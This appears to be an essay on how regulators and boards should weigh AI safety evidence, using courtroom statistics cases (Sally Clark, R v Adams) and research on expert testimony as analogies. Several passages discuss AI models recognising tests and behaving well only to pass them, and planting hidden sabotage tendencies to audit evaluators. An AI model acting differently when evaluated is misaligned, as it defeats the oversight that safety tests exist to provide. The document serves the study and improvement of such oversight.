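Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks much of the argument about auditors comes too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) agrees that outside groups could usefully verify companies' promises and evaluate their safety cases, but she worries that there is not yet enough to verify. Accountants can audit a company's books because their profession has agreed on what the entries mean. AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that somebody could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a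 settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that test.

If so, an auditor's approval is mostly the auditor's opinion. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it must rely on judgments whose basis nobody else can see. If companies published the evidence, researchers the companies had not chosen could analyse it and disagree in public. Lay readers would hear about the disagreement even though most of them would never look at the data.

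The May review partly supports her. Anyone with the questionnaire could have seen that its lowest option went up to 50 per cent. But it took a reviewer with access to find out what had happened with the missing answer, because a company was unlikely to publish its private messages with five employees.

Cotra had not worked on the November assessment and could read only its public form, so she had to infer what the missing evidence might have shown. She started from METR's headline figure, a doubling of progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better research methods, so she reasoned that the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, and in her simple model the speed-up in labour is the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Since good ideas get harder to find, she raised the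 estimate to perhaps ten times by now. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve. She calls the result very uncertain, and it has every weakness of the headline figure. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which is a reasonable reading of the public documents, but the evidence that could best confirm or refute it was redacted. Anthropic had just told prospective investors, in the filing for its share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

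Publishing more would show rivals how to go faster. Instead, someone the company did not pick could read the full text. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the unredacted assessment, and endorses a proposal to subpoena it. Legislators would need their own advisers because they lack the expertise to judge the evidence.

OpenAI uses safety cases differently. "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) describes a procedure in which staff prepare these cases and the company requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before release. Anthropic's August report also has a section on review before internal use, but the report as a whole describes the situation a month before it was published. A safety case that people must finish before a decision can still change that decision. Outside readers benefit less, because they learn from OpenAI's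 description only that somebody will weigh an argument, and they need to see the argument itself to judge it.

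## The Sally Clark case and the misreading of statistical evidence

Readers can still misread the evidence they see, especially numbers. The best-known example in English law is the trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. On 9 November 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both boys, by a majority of ten to two. The medical experts disagreed about how the boys had died, but the press seized on the testimony of Sir Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like the Clarks was 1 in 73 million.

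### How Meadow got 1 in 73 million

A cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is a baby's death from natural causes that nobody can identify. Meadow relied on a large government-funded study of such deaths that was about to come out. The statistician Philip Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, gives the overall rate Meadow quoted as 1 in 1,300 births. In families with no smoker, a wage earner and a mother over 26, the rate fell to 1 in 8,543. The Clarks met all three conditions, so Meadow multiplied that figure by itself:

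1/8,543 × 1/8,543 ≈ 1/73,000,000

He told the jury that Britain has about 700,000 births a year, so this would happen by chance about once a century. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National four years running.

The correct rule for two events is:

chance of both = chance of the first × chance of the second, given that the first has happened

Meadow used the same probability for both deaths, which is right only if one cot death in a family makes another no more likely. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) called his approach statistically invalid because unknown genetic or environmental factors might put some families at much higher risk. Dawid mentions studies that put the rate of a second cot death at about 1 in 1,700. Using that figure for the second death gives a probability of about 1 in 14.5 million for both deaths, five times as high as Meadow's.

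The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) points out a further mistake in the "once a century" remark. The 1 in 73 million figure applied only to families with the Clarks' low-risk features, but the 700,000 births a year were to all families. If Meadow had squared the overall rate of 1 in 1,300 instead, he would have got about 1 in 1.7 million, or one such family every two and a half years.

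The study's text included warnings that the figures took no account of other factors that run in families, and that it would be inappropriate to assume maltreatment after a second death. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the jury saw the table of rates but not these warnings, and Meadow did not mention them. One of the study's editors did tell the jury that squaring the figure was an oversimplification, and the judge warned them not to convict on statistics. The appeal judges still suspected that the Grand National comparison had a major effect on the jury.

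AI developers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose each of two filters misses 1 harmful request in 100. If half the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, 1 in 200 gets past both, rather than the 1 in 10,000 a developer would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Even if the figure had been correct, the jury could not have worked out from it alone how likely Clark was to be guilty. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to mistake the probability of the evidence given innocence for the probability of innocence given the evidence. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but the jury already knew that something very rare had happened. Dawid points out that if rarity alone were a reason to disbelieve an event, one could conclude that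 both boys were still alive, because it was always very unlikely that both would die.

The Royal Statistical Society explained that the jury had to compare two explanations, cot death and murder, and that two murders in one family are also very rare. Dawid applied Meadow's method to official statistics and estimated the chance of a double murder at about 1 in 2 billion. Among 2 billion families like the Clarks, one would expect about 27 double cot deaths and one double murder. If nothing else were known, the chance that two babies who died in one family had been murdered would be about 3.5 per cent.

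Dawid calls the murder figure at least as spurious as Meadow's, and uses it only to show what the court should have considered. The medical evidence could also have raised or lowered the answer substantially. The philosopher Neven Sesardic objects more broadly, finding all three steps of the statisticians' reasoning problematic. Better estimates might well change the 3.5 per cent a great deal, but nobody can calculate a probability of guilt from the rarity of cot deaths without also estimating how rare murder is.

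English judges already knew about the fallacy. In 1993 they had overturned Andrew Deen's conviction, partly because prosecution witnesses had made the error when presenting a DNA match. The Royal Statistical Society worried that the courts had learned to look for it in DNA cases but not elsewhere.

### What the appeal judges did

Clark lost her first appeal in October 2000. Dawid and another statistician had prepared reports for the defence, but the judges declined to hear them in person, and one remarked that the point was "hardly rocket science". The judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was "merely a distraction", but upheld the convictions because they thought the rest of the evidence overwhelming.

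That evidence was incomplete. The pathologist, Alan Williams, had sent samples from the second boy, Harry, for laboratory tests, which found bacteria in his spinal fluid. Williams decided that the bacteria had not caused the death and left the results out of his statements. The jurors came close to finding out when they asked in court whether there were blood tests for Harry, but the answers, though accurate, did not mention the abnormal results. The Court of Appeal did not think that Williams had acted in bad faith, and summed up his approach as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it". Similarly, METR's reviewers found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey only because they could ask the company about it.

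Clark's supporters eventually found the results in hospital records, and the court quashed both convictions in January 2003 because of the medical evidence. It also said that the statistics should never have gone before the jury as they did, and would probably have been sufficient grounds for appeal by themselves.

### Bayes' theorem in R v Adams

In another case, a defence team tried to teach jurors the correct calculation. Denis Adams stood trial for rape in January 1995. His DNA matched the attacker's, and the prosecution's expert put the chance of a match with a random innocent man at 1 in 200 million. The defence argued the chance might be as high as 1 in 2 million. All the other evidence favoured Adams. The victim did not pick him out at an identification parade and said he did not look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi.

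The defence called a statistician, Peter Donnelly, to explain how to combine such different kinds of evidence. His method uses the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. Write G for "guilty", I for "innocent" and E for the evidence, and read P(E | G) as "the probability of E if G is true". The probability that a man is guilty and that the evidence turns up can be written in two ways:

P(G | E) × P(E) = P(E | G) × P(G)

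The same holds for innocence:

P(I | E) × P(E) = P(E | I) × P(I)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

P(G | E) / P(I | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | I)] × [P(G) / P(I)]

By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the odds of guilt after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, P(E | G) / P(E | I). The prosecutor's fallacy is quoting P(E | I) as if it were P(I | E), which leaves out the odds before the evidence.

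Dawid works through the case using the defence's DNA figure. About 200,000 men could have committed the crime, so he starts with a probability of about 1 in 200,000 that Adams is guilty.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for guilt | Odds on guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 200,000 |
| DNA match | 2,000,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Victim does not identify him (10% likely if guilty, 90% if innocent) | 1/9 | 10 to 9 |
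| Girlfriend gives an alibi (25% likely if guilty, 50% if innocent) | 1/2 | 5 to 9 |

Odds of 5 to 9 correspond to a probability of about 36 per cent. With the prosecution's figure of 1 in 200 million, the same steps give 98 per cent, so the dispute over the size of the DNA figure mattered. Donnelly offered the other percentages only as illustrations and told jurors to use their own.

The jury convicted Adams, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 1996 because the judge had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use Bayes' theorem. *Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) describes how jurors at the retrial received calculators and a form with spaces for their own probabilities. The second jury also convicted him, and he lost his second appeal.

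In the 1996 ruling *Regina v Adams*, the judges objected that putting a percentage on one piece of evidence in isolation is artificial, and that twelve jurors with different percentages could only take an average that reflected nobody's view. In 1997, the court held that complex theorems should not be used in straightforward rape cases because they confuse and distract juries, according to LCCSA's case summary *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997).

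The point about averaging is a fair criticism of the form, but jurors who never write down a number disagree just as much and still have to resolve their disagreements. Dawid replies that common sense, which the judges preferred, is a poor guide to this kind of evidence. Neither side could show whether the lesson had helped, since nobody knows how the jurors reasoned. Balding thought it might be best for lawyers and expert witnesses to learn the rules themselves and then explain evidence more carefully in ordinary language.

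### What a passed safety test is worth

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that 95 per cent of safe models and 40 per cent of dangerous ones pass a certain test. A regulator learns that a model has passed. The likelihood ratio for danger is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, and the odds on danger before the test were 10 to 90:

odds on danger after a pass = (0.40 / 0.95) × (10 / 90) ≈ 0.047

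That is a probability of about 4.5 per cent. The calculation is easier to follow as counts of 1,000 models:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Dangerous | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. A failure is much stronger evidence, because 60 of the 105 models that fail are dangerous, which raises the probability to 57 per cent.

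A company director might hear that 95 per cent of safe models pass and conclude that a model that passes is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Here that conclusion is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence. If 500 of 1,000 models were dangerous, 475 safe models and 200 dangerous ones would pass, and a model that passed would be only 70 per cent likely to be safe. Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, so a developer would do better to show the result for several assumed shares than for one.

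The test is much less informative if models can tell they are being tested. Suppose that every dangerous model recognises the test and behaves well enough to pass 95 per cent of the time, just like a safe one. Then 95 dangerous models pass along with the 855 safe ones. Of the 950 that pass, 10 per cent are dangerous, the same share the regulator started with. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass carries no information. The regulator would see the same result on paper whether or not the models had recognised the test. Anthropic's admission that its models might recognise tests more often than it believes therefore matters a great deal to the rest of its argument.

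### No failures in 300 runs

Developers often report that a model never failed a test. Suppose Larkfield sends its model Heron 300 harmful requests and Heron refuses them all. If Heron's true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

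The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is. If Larkfield used the method on many models, the limit it calculated would be at least as high as the true failure rate at least 95 per cent of the time. The probability that Heron's own failure rate is below 1 per cent also depends on what was known about Heron beforehand, so treating the 95 per cent as that probability repeats the prosecutor's fallacy.

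Larkfield has also multiplied 300 probabilities together, just as Meadow multiplied two, which is valid only if the runs are independent. If the 300 requests are really ten requests in thirty wordings each, and Heron treats all the wordings alike, Larkfield has run only ten tests, and the limit is about 26 per cent.

Several other assumptions can fail:

- The requests must resemble those Heron will meet in use. Real attackers keep looking for the wording that works.
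- Whoever marks the answers must notice every failure. If the marker misses half of them, the limit doubles to 2 per cent.
- Larkfield must report all its runs, and must sell the same version of Heron that it tested.
- Heron must not behave better because it has recognised the test.

Even if every assumption holds, a limit of 1 per cent allows up to 10,000 failures in a million harmful requests. Larkfield would need about 3 million runs without a failure to support a limit of one in a million.

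### Chances and counts

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) traces the fallacy's name to Thompson and Schumann's *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). Thompson and Schumann also tested how often people commit the fallacy. They gave 144 undergraduates a description of a robbery by a man in a ski mask. A hair in the mask matched the suspect's. Half the students read that there was only a 2 per cent chance of a match if the suspect was innocent. The others read that 2 per cent of people would match, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

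In the group that read about a chance, 16 of 72 students put the probability of guilt at exactly 98 per cent, consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 3 of 72 in the group that read about 20,000 people. Thompson and Schumann also looked for the opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, in which people dismiss a match as irrelevant because so many others would match too. Six students in the first group and twelve in the second gave the match no weight, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

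Most students committed neither fallacy but underestimated the probability of guilt. Applying Bayes' theorem to their own starting estimates would have given an average of 93 per cent. Their average answer was 72 per cent in the first group and 53 per cent in the second. Including the count prevented one error but left readers further from the right answer, perhaps because it drew attention to 20,000 other people rather than to how few of them were suspects.

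In a second experiment, 73 students read a fallacious argument for each side about a blood type that 1 person in 100 has. Reading both arguments did not help them much. Fifty called the defence's argument correct, 21 called the prosecution's correct, and only 16 saw that both were wrong. The detective in the story had put the chance of guilt at 10 per cent before the blood evidence, which should have raised it to 92 per cent. The students' average estimate was 28 per cent.

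Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, got much better results with natural frequencies, a different kind of count that keeps everyone in one imagined population, as in "40 of the 895 that pass". In one of their examples, 10 people in a population of 10 million have a certain DNA profile, while laboratory errors would produce about 30,000 false matches. A person who matches, with no other evidence against him, has a 10 in 30,010 chance of really having the profile.

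Researchers gave 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany two realistic rape case files, which took them more than an hour and a half on average. Each person read one file with the expert's figures as probabilities and the other with the same figures as natural frequencies, which are counts. With probabilities, only one student and a few of the professionals worked out the right answers. With natural frequencies, 40 to 50 per cent of the students and 70 to 75 per cent of the jurists did. Guilty verdicts were also between 50 and 100 per cent more common with probabilities. Bonuses for correct answers made no difference. People who had just solved the problem with natural frequencies failed when they saw it again with probabilities, so the format had made the problem easier without teaching them the method.

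*Communicating statistical information* (Hoffrage et al., 2000) argues for natural frequencies in medicine and education as well as law. The format would probably suit AI test results too, since the arithmetic is the same. But Lindsey and colleagues could give their readers an error rate and the frequency of a DNA profile, whereas a developer who wants to write "40 of the 895" must first assume how many of the 1,000 models are dangerous. Readers who see the result in a table may mistake that assumption for a measurement.

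### Weak evidence that counts against its own side

In the invented AI test, a safe model is 2.4 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. A pass is weak evidence of safety, so it should make a reader slightly more confident that the model is safe. But a reader who is told that the evidence is weak may become less confident instead.

*The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. Some read an expert's likelihood ratio as a number, and others read the phrase that forensic scientists recommend for it. According to NASW, the American association of science writers, mock jurors who saw a ratio of 4.5 in favour of guilt thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before. Those who read that the evidence was "weak or limited" thought him less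 likely to be guilty, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect.

Readers who lose confidence when shown weak evidence may be reasoning sensibly. People expect a prosecutor to bring the best evidence available, so a weak exhibit suggests that there is nothing better. A developer also chooses what goes into its safety case, and a board could reasonably wonder why it included a weak test. But if honestly calling a test weak lowers confidence, developers have a reason to leave such tests out or overstate them. Giving the strength of the evidence as a number avoids some of this problem. A picture may not, because a later experiment by Martire's group found the same effect when the evidence was shown as a cross just to the guilty side of "neutral" on a line. It is also unclear whether weak evidence of safety would have this effect, since in the 2013 experiments it appeared when weak evidence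 favoured the prosecution but not when it favoured the defence.

### Whether experts should state likelihood ratios at all

Most specialists in forensic statistics want experts to report likelihood ratios, mainly because this divides the work properly between expert and jury. The expert says how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. The jury, which has heard the rest of the case, decides how likely each explanation is before and after taking that evidence into account. An expert who says that the defendant is probably guilty is doing the jury's job. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, list forensic and statistical bodies in Britain, Europe, America and Australia that support the approach, and call the alternatives logically untenable.

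Jurors may not understand the ratios. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the research doesn't yet show which format is best. In most of the studies that checked, people did give more weight to larger ratios, but nearly all of these studies compared only two values, often very far apart, such as 100 and a million. From the combined results, the reviewers suspect that people may only distinguish ratios below a threshold, somewhere between 100 and 450, from ratios above it. If so, readers of AI safety cases would have trouble telling a test with a ratio of 2 from one with a ratio of 20, because both fall below the threshold, even though the difference between them is large.

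Readers also have preconceptions about how much a type of evidence can prove. In one of the reviewed studies, people responded to the difference between 100 and a million for DNA but not for footprints, perhaps because they did not believe a footprint could be that conclusive. In another, 18 per cent of those who compared two chances of a coincidental match thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million. An earlier review by Eldridge, quoted by Morrison and colleagues, found that jurors do not understand numerical testimony well, though they may prefer to hear it. Judges also misunderstand statistical evidence, and the reviewers call a 2010 English appeal ruling an infamous example.

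Science News' *Courts’ use of statistics should be put on trial* quotes Norman Fenton and his colleagues, who regret that Bayesian reasoning has had little effect on legal practice outside paternity cases. *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios (2022)* compares likelihood ratios with plainer testimony, in which experts report how well they perform and how often they make mistakes.

For AI tests, a developer could report error rates and still give a regulator what it needs to calculate a likelihood ratio. It could publish both pass rates, 95 per cent for safe models and 40 per cent for dangerous ones, and the regulator's statistician could divide the first by the second. The developer would then have to explain how it knew the rate for dangerous models, perhaps by training some models to be dangerous on purpose and seeing how many the test caught.

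## Cross-examination, opposing experts and judicial screening in court

When a developer publishes pass rates from a safety test and a critic disputes them, a regulator who cannot rerun the test has to decide which expert to believe. Judges and juries constantly face the same choice, and psychologists have studied how they make it, mostly in the United States. American courts rely on three safeguards: the judge screens expert evidence before the jury hears it, the opposing lawyer cross-examines the expert, and the other side may call its own expert. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described cross-examination and contrary evidence as the appropriate ways to attack evidence that is "shaky but admissible". Later experiments suggest that these methods expose only some of the faults in expert evidence.

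### How judges screen experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies and found none showing that the drug harmed human foetuses. The families' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemistry and new analyses of old data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because specialists did not generally accept the methods. Many American courts had required general acceptance since 1923.

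The Supreme Court made general acceptance one factor among several. Trial judges now have to decide whether an expert's method is reliable, and the Court suggested what they might consider. The same questions suit Larkfield's safety case for Heron:

| Daubert factor | What a judge asks | What a regulator could ask Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Could a test show the theory to be false, and has anyone run one? | What result would have convinced you that Heron was dangerous? |
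| Peer review | Have other specialists examined the work? | Has anyone outside the company read the methods and the logs? |
| Error rate | How often does the method give a wrong answer? | How often does your test pass a model that you know to be dangerous? |
| Standards | Do rules control how people use the method? | Did you fix the one-hour limit before you saw any results? |
| General acceptance | Do specialists in the field rely on the method? | Do other companies and institutes use this test? |

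The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, quotes the Court's view that the inquiry is "a flexible one" and concerns methods rather than conclusions. A judge could therefore admit testimony from an expert who turned out to be wrong about Bendectin.

Judges became stricter after the decision. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes research by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who studied reported court opinions from before and after it. The likelihood that the reliability of an expert's evidence came up rose from 68–71 per cent to 76–89 per cent, and judges more often found the expert unreliable. Stricter screening helps a jury only if judges exclude the right experts.

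For *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges. Ninety-one per cent approved of their role as gatekeepers, but only 52 per cent thought their education had prepared them for it. When asked what the Daubert factors meant, only about one judge in twenty clearly understood testability or error rates. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, which a judge can check without understanding the study.

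A judge who cannot define an error rate might still sense that a study is bad. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) tested this in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*. They asked Florida judges to read about research that an expert wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about a study with one of three flaws: it had no control group, the people running it knew which result to expect, or it had a confound, meaning a second difference between the groups that could explain the result by itself. Kovera and McAuliff also varied whether a peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

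Seventeen per cent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the study's quality nor its publication made any difference. A judge's decision to admit a study therefore carries no information about its quality (a likelihood ratio of 1). Scientific training helped somewhat, as trained judges rated the sound study higher and the confounded study lower than untrained judges did.

Nearly two decades later, Chorn and Kovera (2019) found much the same with a different kind of evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises their work. The researchers gave 111 judges and 95 lawyers a psychologist's proposed testimony about a person's intelligence. In one version, the psychologist had used a highly reliable test (one that gives consistent results) without expecting a particular score. In another, she had used the same test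 but expected a particular score. In a third, she had no expectation but used a less reliable test. The judges' ratings and decisions did not differ between the versions. Lawyers rated the less reliable test lower, but were no more likely to try to exclude testimony based on it.

Lawyers' objections to expert evidence don't help judges much in assessing its quality. In an earlier study that Chorn and Kovera review, 95 per cent of lawyers said they would try to exclude an opponent's expert, whatever the quality of the research. A regulator could likewise expect a critic who opposes every release to object whatever the quality of the evidence. The regulator would then learn almost nothing from the fact that the critic objected, and would have to look at the reasons.

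Screening can also do harm. Chorn and Kovera describe research in which people were less critical of scientific evidence when it was presented in a trial, probably because they assumed that a judge had checked it. If the judge's decision is no guide to the quality of the evidence, that extra trust is unearned. The public could likewise assume that a state office has checked the risk summary an AI company filed with it, when the office may only have received it.

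### Who has to show that evidence is reliable

Some judges let doubtful experts testify by treating faults in their methods as a question of weight, which the jury decides, rather than admissibility, which the judge decides. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), this was part of the reason for the 2023 amendment of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must now convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

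The amendment clarifies who must prove what, but it does not make judges better at recognising a confound. A regulator could usefully adopt the part about burden of proof, so that Larkfield has to show its test is reliable, rather than the critic having to show it is not. The "more likely than not" standard is less suitable for a regulator. If a safety case depends on four independent claims that are each 60 per cent likely to be true, each claim meets the standard, but the chance that all four are true is only 13 per cent (0.6<sup>4</sup>). A regulator who checked each claim separately could therefore approve a safety case that was probably unsound. Even for a single claim, a 51 per cent chance that a test works would be a poor reason to accept a risk of catastrophe.

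Federal rule-makers have had more trouble with evidence that AI systems produce. Rule 702 covers an AI tool when an expert uses it, but a police officer might run a face-recognition program without knowing how it works and report the answer to the jury. In May 2025, the advisory committee on evidence rules voted 8 to 1 to seek comments on a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such "machine-generated" evidence to the standards of Rule 702. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department cast the dissenting vote and that the public had until February 2026 to comment.

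Most of those who responded thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. It then decided to consult specialists before going further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee met again on 15 October. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate question of whether a recording is genuine. Since then, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

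The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the ban and its many exceptions to what an AI told them. The committee had doubted that hearsay law would apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin would address this by changing the definition of hearsay, which would at least give judges rules they already know.

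The draft note to Rule 707 is useful to AI regulators even if the rule never takes effect, because developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. Furman and his colleagues would have judges consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to it. Under the note, if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, a judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable, though good validation studies with a low error rate could overcome this. Nobody can yet fully explain how frontier models reach their answers, so a developer who relied on an AI grader would need such studies.

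### Sensitivity and general distrust

A courtroom safeguard may make jurors more sensitive to the quality of evidence, or it may just make them doubt every expert. Psychologists who test safeguards have to separate these two effects, which can look identical.

Suppose that jurors believe 80 per cent of good experts and 70 per cent of bad ones. After one kind of cross-examination they believe 50 per cent of the good and 40 per cent of the bad. They have become more distrustful, but they are no better at telling the two apart. After another kind they believe 78 per cent of the good and 30 per cent of the bad, which is a large improvement. The measure that matters is the change in the gap:

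gain in sensitivity = (good − bad, with the safeguard) − (good − bad, without it)

This figure is zero for the first kind of cross-examination and 38 percentage points for the second. A researcher who showed jurors only bad experts would see belief fall after both kinds and might wrongly conclude that both had worked.

Some courts let a psychologist explain to the jury what makes eyewitnesses more or less accurate. This testimony often makes jurors distrust eyewitnesses in general without helping them judge which ones are reliable. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* reports a review by Leippe and Eisenstadt of 12 experiments from before 1995. The psychologist's testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of the 12. Eight of the experiments could also measure whether jurors got better at telling reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones, and they did in only two.

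For an AI regulator, this is a warning about lectures on the limits of testing. An expert could accurately explain that models may recognise tests, that samples are small and that graders make mistakes, and still leave listeners as suspicious of a careful test as of a careless one. Listeners need to hear which of these problems affects the test in front of them.

### What cross-examination can expose

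Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) ran one of the first experiments on whether cross-examination helps jurors judge scientific quality. Mock jurors watched a filmed sexual harassment trial in which an expert presented research. The experimenters varied the research's construct validity (how well it measured what it claimed to measure) and whether the lawyer asked scientifically informed questions about its weaknesses. Jurors who heard the informed questions were no better at telling the stronger research from the weaker.

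In their second experiment, Chorn and Kovera tested cross-examination under favourable conditions. The psychologist told 192 mock jurors in plain terms how reliable her intelligence test was. In the version with biased testing, she admitted that her result could be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. Jurors still did not judge the good testing more favourably than the bad. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have been ineffective, but say it is unclear what else a lawyer could have added.

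Cross-examination has been better at exposing simpler faults. It helped jurors notice a missing control group in two earlier experiments, perhaps because comparing one group with another is a familiar idea. Larkfield's one-hour limit may be a similarly simple fault, since anyone can see that an attacker might keep going for longer. A director would probably find it much harder to spot the problem with 300 test requests that are really ten requests reworded.

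Bias is also easier to grasp in some settings than others. For *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) recruited people who had come to a county courthouse for jury service. The participants read about a dentist who had matched a suspect's teeth to a bite mark. According to Knowt's *Study Notes*, a summary of the experiment, there were 225 participants and four versions of the testimony. In the first, laboratory procedures had kept the dentist from learning that police considered the suspect a gang member. In the second, he had learned this but said he had ignored it. In the third, he had taken it into account, and in the fourth, nobody raised the subject.

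Jurors rated the dentist who had not seen the information most credible, about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the one who said he had ignored it. The one who admitted using it scored only slightly lower than the one who said he had ignored it. The jurors were right to trust an expert who had not seen the information over one who said he had ignored it, because people are poor judges of their own bias. Likewise, a regulator should give little weight to Larkfield's assurance that a launch date did not influence its graders, and much more to evidence that the graders did not know the date or which model they were grading.

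The experiment also included questions that got the dentist to concede that a match was partly a matter of his own judgment. These questions made jurors find him less credible and made them less likely to convict. But every juror read about the same subjective method, so this result alone cannot show whether jurors had become more discerning or only more distrustful. In 2016 a panel of scientific advisers to the US president concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards. Jurors rated the dentist more highly when the suspect's background was hidden from him, but that precaution does nothing to fix a method that may not work. Readers of a safety case could likewise be impressed by blind grading in a test that measures the wrong thing.

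Error rates from realistic tests may help more. Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett (2020), in *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence*, studied how jurors respond to a forensic examiner's results on blind proficiency tests, in which examiners receive planted samples without knowing that they are tests. In the first experiment, with 1,398 participants recruited online, jurors convicted less often when the examiner had a poor record than when they did not know the examiner's record, but a good record did not increase convictions. In the second, with 1,420 online participants, cross-examination reduced guilty votes when the examiner had a poor record.

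That is close to what a regulator wants, because the damage fell on weak experts. An AI evaluator could earn a similar record if a regulator occasionally gave it a model with a planted fault, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, and published how often the evaluator found the fault. If a critic can say that an evaluator missed four of ten planted faults, a board can use that more easily than an argument about methods.

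Decision makers may notice that some evidence is stronger than other evidence without changing their decision. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts did not consistently follow these ratings. They also rated one kind of intuition above another, although neither had research behind it. A regulator could tie its decision more closely to the quality of the evidence by writing down, before hearing it, which faults would lead it to refuse approval.

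Mock jurors usually read or watch the evidence once, decide alone and cannot ask questions. *Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment in which jurors also deliberated in groups. They heard a strong expert for one side and a weak expert for the other, and every lawyer asked about matters such as credentials. For half the participants, the lawyers also asked questions that exposed flaws in the weak expert's research. These questions helped jurors see the difference between the experts, partly by making their deliberation more productive. The researchers suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from such questions because they left out deliberation.

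Jurors who favoured the scientifically sound verdict persuaded the others more often when they discussed the experts' credentials and similar matters as well as the science. Discussing the science more was not enough by itself for a group to succeed. Talking about credentials helped in this experiment because those jurors were already right, but a director who was wrong could use credentials just as effectively to persuade others.

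Boards and regulators deliberate too, so the group results are a better guide for them than most of the other experiments. They can also ask follow-up questions, but researchers have hardly tested the effect of doing so. Chorn and Kovera invited judges to write questions for the expert, and a small share wrote questions that would have exposed the faults. Nobody answered them, so the experiment could not show whether the answers would have helped.

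### When the other side calls an expert

Larkfield's critic may be an expert in AI rather than a lawyer. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert could educate jurors about poor research. Mock jurors read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence, and the quality of that expert's research varied. Some jurors read no testimony from a prosecution expert, some read ordinary testimony from one, and some read testimony that directly addressed the faults in the defence expert's methods.

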